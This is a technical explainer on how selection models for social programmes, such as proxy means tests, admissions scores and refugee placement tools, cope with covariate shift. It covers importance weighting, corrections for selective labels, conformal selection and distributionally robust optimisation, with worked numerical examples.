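# Distributional robustness under covariate shift in selecting applicants for social programmes

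## How selection models work and how applicant pools change

A predictive model is distributionally robust if it stays accurate when the people it scores differ from the people in its training data. Many governments, charities, schools and aid agencies have fewer grants or places than applicants and use a model to help them choose. They fit the model to records of past applicants, or to a survey, and then apply it to new people, who may include more farmers or more pupils from weak schools. Statisticians call this change a covariate shift if only the mix of recorded characteristics (covariates) has changed, and a farmer with a given house and family, for example, is still as likely to be poor as before. A covariate shift can raise a model's error rate considerably.

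A programme would like to select applicants by an outcome Y, such as how poor the household is or whether the student will graduate, but nobody knows Y on the day of the decision. It therefore uses a model f to turn each applicant's characteristics X, such as age, schooling and the material of the roof, into a score f(X) that stands in for Y. The programme scores the whole applicant pool, meaning everyone it considers in one round, sorts people by score and hands out places until none are left. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) describes this arrangement with two fractions, the share of people the programme wants to reach and the share it has the capacity to screen. These can differ. An agency might want to find the poorest 5% but have the staff to screen only 1%, or it might screen 10% to catch the 5% because its predictions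 are rough. The paper measures success by the share of the worst-off group that is screened.

### The proxy means test

The most widespread model of this kind is the proxy means test. An ordinary means test checks an applicant's income against tax records, as agencies in rich countries can do. In most poorer countries those records are missing, patchy or out of date, so officials predict a household's consumption from traits an interviewer can record in a short visit. *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2016) traces the term to Grosh and Baker in 1995. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that over fifty low- and middle-income countries, with a combined population of more than a billion, now use such tests.

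Building one takes two sets of data. For a sample of perhaps 5,000 to 20,000 households, interviewers record consumption in detail, which is slow and expensive, together with some simple traits. For every household that might qualify, a registry holds the simple traits alone, usually 10 to 50 of them. An analyst takes the sample and fits a regression:

log(consumption per head) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + error

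The usual fitting method is ordinary least squares, which picks the weights b that minimise the sum of squared errors. The analyst then applies those weights to the registry to predict every household's consumption, and the programme pays the households whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off.

The World Bank handbook *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022) includes a sample formula with weights of 0.4471 for piped water in the dwelling, 0.5607 for cooking with gas, 0.1178 for electric or solar lighting and 0.0881 for secondary schooling. If the outcome is log consumption, as it usually is, piped water multiplies predicted consumption by e^0.4471, or about 1.56. A household with all four traits has predicted consumption about 3.4 times that of an otherwise similar household with none.

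The weights show which traits, such as owning a gas cooker, went together with higher consumption in the survey, not which traits caused it. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* presents the exercise as prediction and makes no causal claim. This makes the formula easy to build, but it also means that the formula relies on associations that may not hold in another place or year.

These models are imprecise even when the population has not changed. Least squares gives equal weight to errors on rich and poor households, and it tends to predict too much consumption for the poorest and too little for the richest. In data from nine African countries, Brown and colleagues found that the standard version helped to keep out the non-poor but also excluded many poor people. Such mistakes are commonly measured by the targeting error. If a programme is meant to reach the poorest 30% and has places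 for exactly 30%, each place given to someone outside that group leaves out someone inside it, so the share of misdirected places equals the share of the group that the programme misses. For a programme of that size, Aiken and colleagues measured an average targeting error of 37.1% across six countries, with a fresh model and fresh data.

### Admissions and refugee placement

Universities use similar models, though the choice of Y is less obvious. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a selective American university where admissions officers see a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score predicts whether the university would admit the applicant, based on its past decisions, so Y is the office's own earlier judgement. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), which studies Danish admissions,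 Y is whether students graduate. A scholarship fund could use either. The choice affects robustness because an office's preferences can change from one year to the next without any change in who is likely to graduate.

Refugee placement is slightly different because everyone gets a place and the decision is where. GeoMatch, a tool from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford and ETH Zurich, predicts how a newcomer would fare in each region and recommends one. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch pilot that began in 2021 and entered a trial phase in 2025, covering 35 labour market regions. Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues object that the system puts the aggregate result ahead of the individual's opportunities. Stanford HAI reports that the aim of the Swiss pilot is employment after three years, and that each canton still receives its set share of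 arrivals. Placement officers may accept, alter or ignore a recommendation, according to Stanford's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*.

### Average risk and the urban and rural example

The population that supplied the training data is the source, and the population to which the programme applies the model is the target. A loss is a number ℓ(f(X), Y) that says how bad a prediction was. For consumption it might be the squared difference between prediction and truth; for a verdict of poor or not poor it might be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The average risk of a model is its expected loss over a population, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the n people in the source data:

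choose f to minimise (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The average that matters to the programme is the one over the target, which Ulichney and Coston (2026) call the target risk in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. Analysts can't compute it at the time of decision because there are no target outcomes. They usually test the model on a held-out part of the source data, which gives a fair estimate of the risk in the source.

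In an invented example, an aid programme's model classifies each applicant as poor or not poor. It misclassifies 10% of urban applicants and 30% of rural ones.

| | Urban share | Rural share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's pool (source) | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| Next year's pool (target) | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The model misjudges 10% of urban applicants and 30% of rural ones. This year 800 of the 1,000 applicants are urban and 200 are rural, so it misjudges 80 urban and 60 rural applicants, or 14% of the total. Next year the pool is 500 urban and 500 rural, so it misjudges 50 and 150, or 20%. The example assumes that the model, its cut-off and the mix of traits within each group stay the same, and that an urban or rural applicant with given traits is as likely to be poor as before. Under these assumptions, the average error is 10% plus 20 percentage points times the rural share.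 The test on held-out data correctly gave 14%, but that figure applies only to this year's mix of applicants. Ulichney and Coston make the general point that when a model's errors are concentrated among kinds of people who become more common, its error in the new pool can be much higher than its test error.

The arithmetic of the shift is the same whatever the reason the model does badly on rural applicants, but the reason affects whether reweighting can help. Rural applicants made up only a fifth of the training data, so fitting them well may have done little to reduce the average training error. If that is the reason, it may help to weight them by the density ratio, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rural applicants here. But perhaps the recorded traits reveal less about consumption in the countryside, where families eat what they grow. In that case, no reweighting will bring the rural error rate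 down from 30% to 10%.

The planner may also not know next year's rural share. If she knows only that it will be between 20% and 50%, the possible pools form a very simple uncertainty set, and the average error will be between 14% and 20%. If the source had contained no rural applicants, she could not have learned their 30% error rate from the data. Most corrections therefore require overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant in the target also occurs in the source.

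### Conditional shift and label shift

The joint distribution of characteristics X and outcomes Y is the product of two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). Covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of applicants, and leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. In a conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same recorded traits go with a different outcome. For example, a secondary school diploma may raise wages by less as more people finish school or as employers come to want other skills. If so, a formula that still gives the diploma last decade's weight will misclassify some poor families as well off.

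Conditional shift could also raise the average error to 20%, as in the urban and rural example. This would happen if the pool stayed 80% urban but the urban error rose from 10% to 17.5% because the old weights no longer fit. Giving rural applicants more weight would not fix that.

Such shifts seem to be common in the kind of data that programmes hold. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders. For example, a registry may record a family's roof and number of children but omit money from a relative abroad. If those remittances stop, families become poorer while their registry entries stay the same.

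In label shift, the reverse of covariate shift, the share of each outcome, P(Y), changes, while the characteristics of people with a given outcome, P(X|Y), stay the same. Suppose 30% of applicants are poor, and that 60% of poor applicants and 20% of the others live under thatch. The programme then introduces a day-long queue. Many better-off families stay away, at the same rate whatever their roof, and the poor share rises to 50%. The probability that an applicant with a thatched roof is poor rises from 0.18/0.32, or 56%, to 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Label shift therefore normally changes the relation of Y to X too, but in a restricted pattern that makes it easier to correct.

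Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, connect the choice between these assumptions to cause and effect. Covariate shift suits cases where X causes Y, and label shift suits cases where Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms. Poverty data fit neither very well, since schooling affects consumption and consumption affects the kind of roof a household has. Even so, Lipton and colleagues point out that when the target data include characteristics but no outcomes, correction is impossible unless the analyst assumes that some part of the distribution has stayed the same. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, say that in practice a shift is nearly always an unknown mixture of all three types. They call the conditional type concept shift.

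### What changes a pool

The simplest cause is that different people apply, for example because an agency sends staff to villages it used to skip or advertises in another language. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Gap* that data on hard-to-reach groups cost more to collect. The people whom new outreach brings in are therefore often the ones the training data covered worst. If outreach changes only who applies, the result is close to a pure covariate shift. Tanzania revised its proxy means test in 2011, 2015 and 2020, each time ahead of a new phase of expansion.

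A move to a new region is harder to classify. Owning livestock may indicate prosperity in a village, but a city family without animals need not be poor. An air conditioner means something different in a hot district than in a mild one. Most countries therefore use separate formulas for different areas, and Indonesia used 500, one for each district. A single model can work if it includes region as a variable and its source data include enough households from the new region. Otherwise the move brings a conditional shift as well as a change in the mix of applicants.

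Applicant pools change over time even if the programme stays the same. Aiken and colleagues cite a study of Rwanda in which 99.9% of households changed on at least one registry trait within four years, and 87% changed in size. Registries typically go five to eight years between updates, and proxy means tests become less accurate in the meantime. Aiken and colleagues class the ageing of registry data as covariate shift, which is reasonable if X means the household's true traits. However, the formula uses the recorded traits, which stay the same while the household's consumption changes. For the data that enter the model, this looks more like a conditional shift.

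An economic shock causes the same problem faster. A family's consumption can collapse within weeks, while its walls, bicycle and schooling stay the same. In a post on its data blog, the World Bank reports that models of every type fail in a similar way after a shock, because their inputs barely change and so their predictions barely change. Using a more flexible algorithm therefore does not help.

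Entry rules change pools too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American universities stopped requiring standardised test scores, and applications rose. Lee and colleagues explain that the university they studied introduced its model partly to have a signal that did not depend on tests. Such a rule change affects both who applies and which characteristics are available for X. When Y is admission itself, one applicant's result also depends on who else applies, as Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) show for New York City high schools in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*. A new pool can therefore change the relation of Y to X even under the same admission rule.

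Programmes also change their own applicant pools. A family that spends its grant on a better roof will score as less poor at the next assessment, and applicants who learn which traits count may adjust or hide them.

The last cause is that the source data record outcomes only for people who were selected. A university learns whether a student graduates only if it admitted the student, and a lender learns about repayment only from approved borrowers. Ulichney and Coston and others call these selective labels. The kind of shift depends on how the earlier selection worked. If officials chose purely on recorded traits X, admitted students resemble rejected applicants with the same X, and the gap between the training data and the full pool is a covariate shift. If officials also used an unrecorded interview, admitted students with a given X were probably more promising than rejected applicants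 with the same X, and a model fitted to the admitted students will be too optimistic about the rest. We cannot tell from the available data which of these happened.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether a model can withstand such changes comes from mathematical proofs, benchmarks, past records and working programmes. A proof can guarantee a limit on the error for every target population in a stated set, but it cannot establish that next year's applicants will belong to that set. Benchmark experiments compare many training methods on the same public data to find which lose the least performance when the population changes. They are a poor guide to how often shifts reduce performance, because researchers choose the data sets. Gardner and colleagues, for example, kept only those on which well-tuned standard models did measurably worse or better in the target population. Tests on past programme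 records are closer to the real decision and can estimate how many places would have gone to the wrong people, but only where someone recorded the outcome. Studying a working programme, ideally with a randomised trial, also shows what happens after the model produces a score, including whether officers ignore it. Such studies are few and slow. In the Swiss refugee pilot, the employment results for each group placed take three years.

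## Correcting for a new pool whose characteristics are known

Once applications close, a programme knows the characteristics of everyone in the new pool but none of their outcomes. It also has last year's records, which contain both. If only the mix of applicants has changed, these two sets of data are usually enough to estimate how well a model will do on the new pool, and sometimes to train a better one. In the urban and rural example, the planner can now calculate next year's rural share from the applications instead of guessing it.

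### Importance weighting

Let pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) be the shares of applicants with characteristics x in the source and the target, and let r(x) be the model's expected loss on such applicants. A covariate shift leaves r(x) unchanged, so the target risk is the sum of pₜ(x) · r(x) over all x. Multiplying and dividing each term by pₛ(x) gives

Σ pₜ(x) · r(x) = Σ pₛ(x) · [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] · r(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source in which each loss counts in proportion to the density ratio w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x). Written with expectations, the identity is

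Eₜ[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = Eₛ[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Statisticians call this importance weighting. In the example, the weight is 2.5 for a rural applicant, as before, and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an urban one.

| | Old records | Weight | Mistakes | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 800 | 0.625 | 80 | 50 |
| Rural | 200 | 2.5 | 60 | 150 |

The weighted mistakes come to 200 in 1,000, or 20%, which is the model's true error rate in the new pool. The planner calculates this without any outcome data from the new applicants.

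She can use the same weights in training by choosing f to minimise (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) instead of the plain average. She should also apply them when she compares candidate models on held-out data, or she will pick the model that best suits last year's pool.

### Estimating the density ratio

Counting is enough to correct for one yes-or-no characteristic, but with thirty, almost every applicant has a unique combination, and nobody can count how common each combination is. *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2019) deals with two such cases: an American health insurer entering a new market, and a mobile-money lender expanding from one East African country to another. Both companies know a lot about the people in the new market but have no data on their outcomes.

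A common solution is to train a classifier to tell old applicants from new ones. The analyst pools the nₛ old and nₜ new applicants, marks each as old or new, and fits a model g(x) for the probability that a person with characteristics x is new. By Bayes' rule the odds of being new are

g(x) / (1 − g(x)) = (nₜ/nₛ) · pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)

so the density ratio is w(x) = (nₛ/nₜ) · g(x)/(1 − g(x)). If both pools in the example have 1,000 people, 500 of the 1,300 urban applicants are new, which gives odds of 500 to 800, or 0.625. Among the 700 rural applicants the odds are 500 to 200, or 2.5. Outcomes play no part in this step.

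The classifier is often a logistic regression. Coston and colleagues note that logistic regression has the lowest variance in large samples if the logistic form is correct, but performs poorly if it is not. Classifier errors distort the weights most for the kinds of people who were rare in the old pool. With pools of equal size, g(x) = 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and g(x) = 0.98 gives a weight of 49, so an error of three percentage points can multiply a person's weight by more than two and a half.

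### Effective sample size and overlap

Weighting removes bias but makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted records decide much of the result. Statisticians often express the cost as an effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (800 · 0.625² + 200 · 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

The 1,000 old records have an effective sample size of 640, meaning they give an estimate about as precise as 640 records drawn from the new pool would. The formula treats losses as equally variable in both groups, but the model's mistakes on rural applicants are more variable, so the true effective sample size is somewhat lower. It falls steeply as the pools become more different. If only 20 of the 1,000 old applicants had been rural, each would have a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would be 78.

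If the source had no rural applicants, calculating their density ratio would mean dividing by zero. Each of the 1,000 urban records would have a weight of 0.5, and their 100 mistakes would contribute 5 percentage points to the new pool's error. The old records hold no information on the other half of the pool, where the model might be wrong about nobody or everybody, so the true error could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Software that rescales the weights to average one would report 10%, which is just the urban error rate and looks normal. Checking the weights before rescaling would reveal the problem, because true density ratios average one over the source and these average 0.5.

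More data from the same source would not help. Coston and colleagues point out that even unlimited data and arbitrarily complex models recover the best predictor only where the source density is positive. A fitted formula will still give a rural applicant a score, but that score depends on the assumption that the urban pattern also holds for rural applicants. In real registries the gaps tend to be less obvious than a missing region. A source may contain rural households and households with a salaried member, but no rural households with a salaried member. Such gaps multiply as a model uses more characteristics, and the programme can close them only by collecting outcomes for the missing kinds of people.

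### Whether reweighting improves the model

Given overlap and good weights, reweighting corrects the evaluation of any model under covariate shift. It does not always improve the model itself.

Suppose a programme knows the true expected outcome E[Y|X] for every kind of applicant, where Y measures how poor a household is. If it has K places and wants to select the households whose total poverty is greatest, it should take the K applicants with the highest E[Y|X]. Any other list leaves out someone with a higher expected outcome than someone on it, and swapping the two raises the expected total. This holds however common each kind of applicant is, so the same ranking rule is best in every pool.

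A similar argument applies to training. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof for models that predict the whole distribution of Y given X, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. At each x, a candidate model's expected loss exceeds the true model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of difference that is never negative. The true model therefore has the lowest expected loss at every x, and so in every mix of applicants. Tian credits the first analysis to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000).

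Even the best possible model for a given set of characteristics may make more mistakes in the new pool if the new applicants are harder to predict. Covariate shift can make a model worse than that only if the family of models is too simple to contain the true relation (misspecification), or if the source has too little data on the kinds of people who have become common in the new pool. The shift can also mislead the programme about a model's accuracy, as happened with the 14% test result.

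Livestock can illustrate misspecification. Suppose that owning animals is equally common in the city and the countryside, but goes with 0.4 more log consumption in the countryside and makes no difference in the city. An analyst fits a formula with a separate baseline for each area but a single livestock coefficient. Ordinary training on the source data, which is 80% urban and 20% rural, gives a coefficient of 0.08, and training with importance weights gives 0.20. In the new 50/50 pool, this change cuts the squared error due to livestock by about a quarter. Separate livestock coefficients for the two areas would be 0 and 0.4 with or without reweighting, and would remove that error entirely.

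In *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) turn this idea into a test. They train one model in the ordinary way and another to minimise worst-case risk (defined in the next section) over a set of possible reweightings, then compare the two models' worst-case losses. A clear difference means no single model in the family is best for all the pools these reweightings represent, so reweighting could help. If there is no difference, ordinary training is probably good enough.

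Wen and colleagues tried the test on ten data sets, most with fewer than 1,000 records. A linear model failed it on two, one about liver disorders and one about the fuel consumption of cars in three cities. On those two, reweighting lowered the error on shifted test data. On the other eight it brought no significant gain, and it sometimes raised the error by adding noise. In one of the eight, which covered 1,523 cancer patients, reweighting did not significantly improve predictions of survival time, even when the model was trained mostly on patients at stage 4 and tested mostly on patients at earlier stages. With a more flexible model, reweighting no longer made a significant difference on the two data sets where the linear model had failed the test.

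These data sets are small, and the researchers created most of the shifts themselves, but the results fit the theory. For proxy means tests, many of which are plain linear regressions, they suggest trying a richer formula first, such as one with separate weights by area, and reweighting the training data only if the simple formula has to stay. Reweighting the evaluation is worthwhile in either case.

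### Outcomes known only for people selected earlier

So far the old records have included everyone's outcomes. A programme with selective labels has to correct for its own past choices as well as for the new pool. Ulichney and Coston work out how to evaluate a model when both problems occur together. Let D = 1 if the programme recorded a past applicant's outcome, let π(x) be the probability of this for an applicant with characteristics x, and let L be the model's loss. Their method needs four assumptions:

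- Among past applicants with the same X, the outcome Y is independent of D, so selection depended only on recorded characteristics and chance.
- The change from source to target is a pure covariate shift.
- Every kind of past applicant had some chance of selection, with π(x) above a fixed positive number.
- The density ratio w(x) stays below some fixed limit, which is a strict form of overlap.

Under these assumptions the target risk equals

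Eₜ[μ(X)] = Eₛ[w(X) · (D/π(X)) · L]

where μ(x) is the model's average loss on past applicants with characteristics x and known outcomes. The weight w(X) turns the old pool into the new one. The weight D/π(X) lets each applicant with a known outcome stand for similar applicants without one.

Suppose that in the running example the programme recorded outcomes for 400 of the 800 urban applicants and only 20 of the 200 rural ones. Among those with recorded outcomes, the model is wrong about 40 urban applicants and 6 rural ones. The combined weights are 0.625/0.5 = 1.25 for urban applicants and 2.5/0.1 = 25 for rural ones, so the weighted mistakes are again 50 and 150.

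| Correction | Estimated error in the new pool |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| For the new mix only | 13.3% |
| For past selection only | 14.0% |
| For both | 20.0% |

Either correction alone leaves most of the gap. The full correction gives the right answer but depends on 20 rural records, and one more mistake among them would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

Ulichney and Coston reduce this dependence with a doubly robust estimator, which combines the weights with a second model, m(x), that predicts the loss of the first:

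estimate = (1/nₜ) · Σ m(xⱼ) + (1/nₛ) · Σ [w(xᵢ)/π(xᵢ)] · (Lᵢ − m(xᵢ))

The first sum runs over the new applicants and the second over past applicants with known outcomes. If m is right, the differences L − m average to zero, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. The second sum corrects the error when m is wrong, provided the weights are right. Suppose m wrongly predicts a 10% error rate for everyone, so that the first term is 10%. The urban differences cancel out, but the 20 rural records contain 6 mistakes, 4 more than m predicts, and each has a weight of 25. This adds 100 mistakes per 1,000, or 10 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 20%.

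In practice both parts are slightly wrong, but the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, which is small if each error is fairly small. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine learning for m, w and π and still calculate ordinary confidence intervals, provided they fit these models on different records from those they use for the final estimate.

The main tests use eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units in American hospitals. Ulichney and Coston trained a model on 1,095 patients from one hospital and estimated its error in three others, using samples of 1,829, 2,120 and 1,049 patients who differed in age or ethnicity. They used 26 real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the model's true error. They recorded outcomes for about 30% of patients, increasingly leaving out the oldest, who were at the highest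 risk. Their estimator had the least bias in all three hospitals. Correcting only for the change of hospital overstated the model's error in all three, and more so as selection grew stronger. When the comparison included noise as well as bias, one of the simpler corrections did about as well as their estimator in two hospitals, and in the third the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

They then used real laboratory results, such as measurements of markers of heart damage. These results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The methods sometimes disagreed widely. For one cardiac marker, the estimates that did not correct for the change of hospital were well below the doubly robust ones in two hospitals. But nobody knows what the results would have been for patients who were not tested, so this comparison cannot show which estimate was closer to the truth.

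The assumptions matter more than the choice of estimator. Ulichney and Coston state that data cannot directly test the first two and can only partly test the third. An analyst can examine the fourth by looking at the characteristics of both pools. In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston violated each assumption in turn. Their estimator performed fairly well with very large density ratios and with a part of the source that had no recorded outcomes. When a hidden variable affected both selection and outcomes, or when the relation of Y to X changed, every method became more biased as the violation grew. These two violations did the most harm, and they involve the assumptions that data cannot directly test.

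A fund that always gave its places to the highest scorers has no outcome data for low scorers, which breaks the third assumption. If it admitted some low scorers after interviews it did not record, the first assumption fails instead. A fund that awards even a small share of its places by lottery across the whole pool avoids both problems, because it knows each applicant's chance of selection.

### Limiting the share of wrong choices

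An average error over the pool includes people whom the programme would never select. A fund may care more about the applicants it selects, and want to be confident that at most 10% of them will fail to graduate. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, offer a procedure for this, and college admission is one of their motivating examples. The procedure aims to select applicants whose outcome Y will exceed a threshold c, while keeping the false discovery rate (the expected share of selected people whose outcome is c or less) below a chosen level q.

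The procedure starts from any prediction model μ̂ and a calibration set, meaning past records that played no part in training it. For each calibration record the analyst calculates a score Vᵢ = Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ), which is negative when the person did worse than predicted. A new applicant j has no outcome yet, so the threshold takes its place: V̂ⱼ = c − μ̂(Xⱼ). The weighted conformal p-value is

pⱼ = [Σ w(Xᵢ) · 1{Vᵢ < V̂ⱼ} + w(Xⱼ)] / [Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(Xⱼ)]

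where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Roughly, it is how often the model overestimates people in the new pool by more than the margin that separates this applicant from the threshold.

For example, a fund wants students whose final mark will be above 50, and the model predicts 70 for a rural applicant. Choosing her would be a mistake if her mark fell at least 20 points short of the prediction. In the calibration set, 16 of 800 urban students and 10 of 200 rural students fell short by more than 20 points. With the weights from the running example, her p-value is (16 · 0.625 + 10 · 2.5 + 2.5)/(1,000 + 2.5), or 0.037. Without weights it would be 0.027, which overstates the evidence in her favour because predictions are less reliable for rural applicants, who have become more common.

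Statisticians usually turn p-values into a list with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With m applicants and a limit of q on the false discovery rate, it finds the largest k for which at least k people have p-values of at most qk/m, and selects those people. At q = 10% and 1,000 applicants, a list of 300 requires 300 p-values of 0.03 or less. The standard proof that the procedure keeps to the limit assumes that the p-values are positively dependent, and Jin and Candès show that weights can destroy this property. Their procedure therefore sets a separate cut-off for each applicant j. It recalculates everyone else's p-value with j added to the calibration data, sets j's p-value to zero and runs Benjamini–Hochberg. If the resulting list has Rⱼ members, j passes when pⱼ is at most qRⱼ/m. A final step prunes the list of those who passed. With a large calibration set, the result is almost the same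 as that of plain Benjamini–Hochberg. The plain version also kept the false discovery rate within the limit in all their experiments.

The guarantee holds for any prediction model and any sample size, though a bad model produces a short list. It requires a pure covariate shift, independent draws of calibration records and new applicants, and exact knowledge of the density ratio. If the analyst estimates the weights from separate data, the limit rises from q to nearly q·γ², where γ is the largest factor by which an estimated weight differs from the true one. Suppose she believes that 40% of the new pool is rural when the true figure is 50%. Her rural weight is then 2 instead of 2.5, so γ is 1.25 and the limit rises from 10% to 15.6%. With thirty characteristics, γ could easily be much larger. The limit applies to the list as a whole, so the wrong choices may be concentrated among rural students.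 The procedure also determines the length of the list, regardless of the number of places available.

Jin and Candès tested the procedure on 41,127 molecules from a search for HIV drugs. Across 200 runs, the share of wrong choices stayed within limits of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random fluctuation. They had created the shift and gave the procedure the true weights, so the test confirms the theorem but is little evidence of how well the procedure would work with estimated weights in a scholarship fund.

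The conformal p-value tends to be too large because it uses the threshold in place of the unknown outcome, so the procedure misses suitable people. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, rank applicants by the estimated odds that Y is c or less, without using p-values. They relax the cut-off as far as they can while keeping the weighted share of wrong choices in the calibration data within the limit. In one simulation without any shift, their method found 70% to 74% of suitable candidates, against 40% to 43% for the conformal method. Most of that gain came from a better prediction model, and the two methods performed about equally well when both used the same misspecified regression.

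In simulations with a covariate shift, Qin and colleagues found that the methods without weights exceeded the limit and that their new method did slightly better than the best weighted conformal version, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without bound. They also ran a test based on data from a trial with schoolchildren, where the aim was to find pupils who would do better with the programme than without it. In the hardest setting, their method exceeded the limit, while the conformal one selected almost none of the right pupils. A fund that has promised its donors a maximum failure rate might prefer missing nearly all the suitable applicants to exceeding that rate.

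The corrections above assume a covariate shift. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, examines a pool in which unsuitable candidates have become more common but their scores follow the same distribution as before, much as in a label shift. If 20% of the old pool and 80% of the new one are unsuitable, a standard unweighted procedure with a 10% limit on wrong choices can select a list in which nearly 40% are wrong. Choi shows that calibrating only against past candidates known to be unsuitable removes this problem. With n such candidates, however, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which sets a minimum length for any non-empty list. With 199 known unsuitable candidates, 1,000 applicants and a limit of 10%, the procedure must select at least 50 people or nobody.

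## Formal definitions of distributional robustness

The corrections described so far require data on the new applicants' characteristics, but a programme often has to choose a model before it has those data. A ministry may fit a proxy means test this year and use it for the next five years on households that nobody has interviewed yet. It cannot calculate density ratios for these future applicant pools, but it can specify the pools it considers possible and assess how badly a model could perform on any of them.

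### Worst-case risk

Let P be the joint distribution of X and Y in the source, and let U be the uncertainty set, a collection of distributions Q that the target might have. The worst-case risk of a model f is

R(f) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] : Q in U }

The supremum is the smallest number that the expected loss never exceeds for any Q in the set. In the examples below, it is the largest expected loss. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing the model with the lowest R(f). This is like choosing a model knowing that an adversary will see it and then pick the pool in U on which it does worst. If U contains only P, DRO minimises the average risk in the source. Adding distributions to U can raise R(f) but never lower it.

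*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Like Scarf's study, early work mostly used sets that contain every distribution with given means or variances. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so these sets include implausible ones however much data the analyst has. Later work mostly uses neighbourhoods of the source distribution, with a radius that sets their size.

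A neighbourhood usually contains infinitely many distributions, so an analyst can't check them one by one. Duality theorems rewrite the maximum expected loss over the neighbourhood as a minimum over one or two extra variables. The analyst can then minimise over those variables and the model's weights together.

### Mixtures of named groups

The simplest sets divide applicants into groups that the programme can identify, such as urban and rural, and let only the groups' shares change. Every pool in the set has the form Q = Σ q_g · P_g, where P_g is the distribution of X and Y within group g in the source and q_g is the group's new share. The model's risk is then Σ q_g · R_g, where R_g is its risk in group g. Because this risk is linear in the shares, the worst case lies at an extreme of the permitted range. For the planner who expects a rural share between 20% and 50%, the worst case is the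 20% error found earlier. If the shares can take any values, it is the error in the worst group, which is 30% in the example. Researchers call this version group DRO, and Kuhn and colleagues credit it to a 2020 paper by Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang.

These sets allow no change within a group. Suppose the rural applicants include families from a hill district, and the model misjudges half of those families. If a drought makes hill families apply in large numbers, the rural error rises above 30%, which a set built on "urban" and "rural" does not cover. The programme would have to define the district as a separate group in advance. Its records must also show who belongs to which group, and sometimes the law prevents that. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of American lenders, who may not ask loan applicants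 about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A programme that cannot name the groups can instead state how small a group it wants to protect. For a fraction α, the set contains every distribution Q that could describe at least a fraction α of the source:

P = β · Q + (1 − β) · Q′ for some β ≥ α and some distribution Q′

This is the same as requiring that no density ratio exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.4, any kind of applicant may disappear or become up to 2.5 times as common as before, but no new kind may enter.

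The worst-case risk over this set is the average loss among the worst-off fraction α of the source. Financial analysts use the same quantity to describe the worst outcomes of a portfolio and call it the conditional value at risk. Its dual form is

R(f) = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] }

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The number η acts as a threshold, and only losses above it enter the average.

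With squared error as the loss, a small α shifts a model's predictions towards groups that the analyst has not identified. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) proves this for a model that predicts a single number for everyone, in a population of hidden groups with different means and equally noisy outcomes. If 90% of people belong to a group with mean 0 and 10% to a group with mean 10, ordinary training predicts 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the robust prediction approaches 5, halfway between the two means, and predictions for the majority are then off by almost 5 instead of 1.

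### Moving X alone, or X and Y together

The definition above does not specify what the adversary may select on. In a joint set, the adversary selects people by their characteristics and outcomes. In an X-only set, the adversary selects by characteristics alone, so P(Y|X) stays fixed and every pool in the set is a covariate shift of the source.

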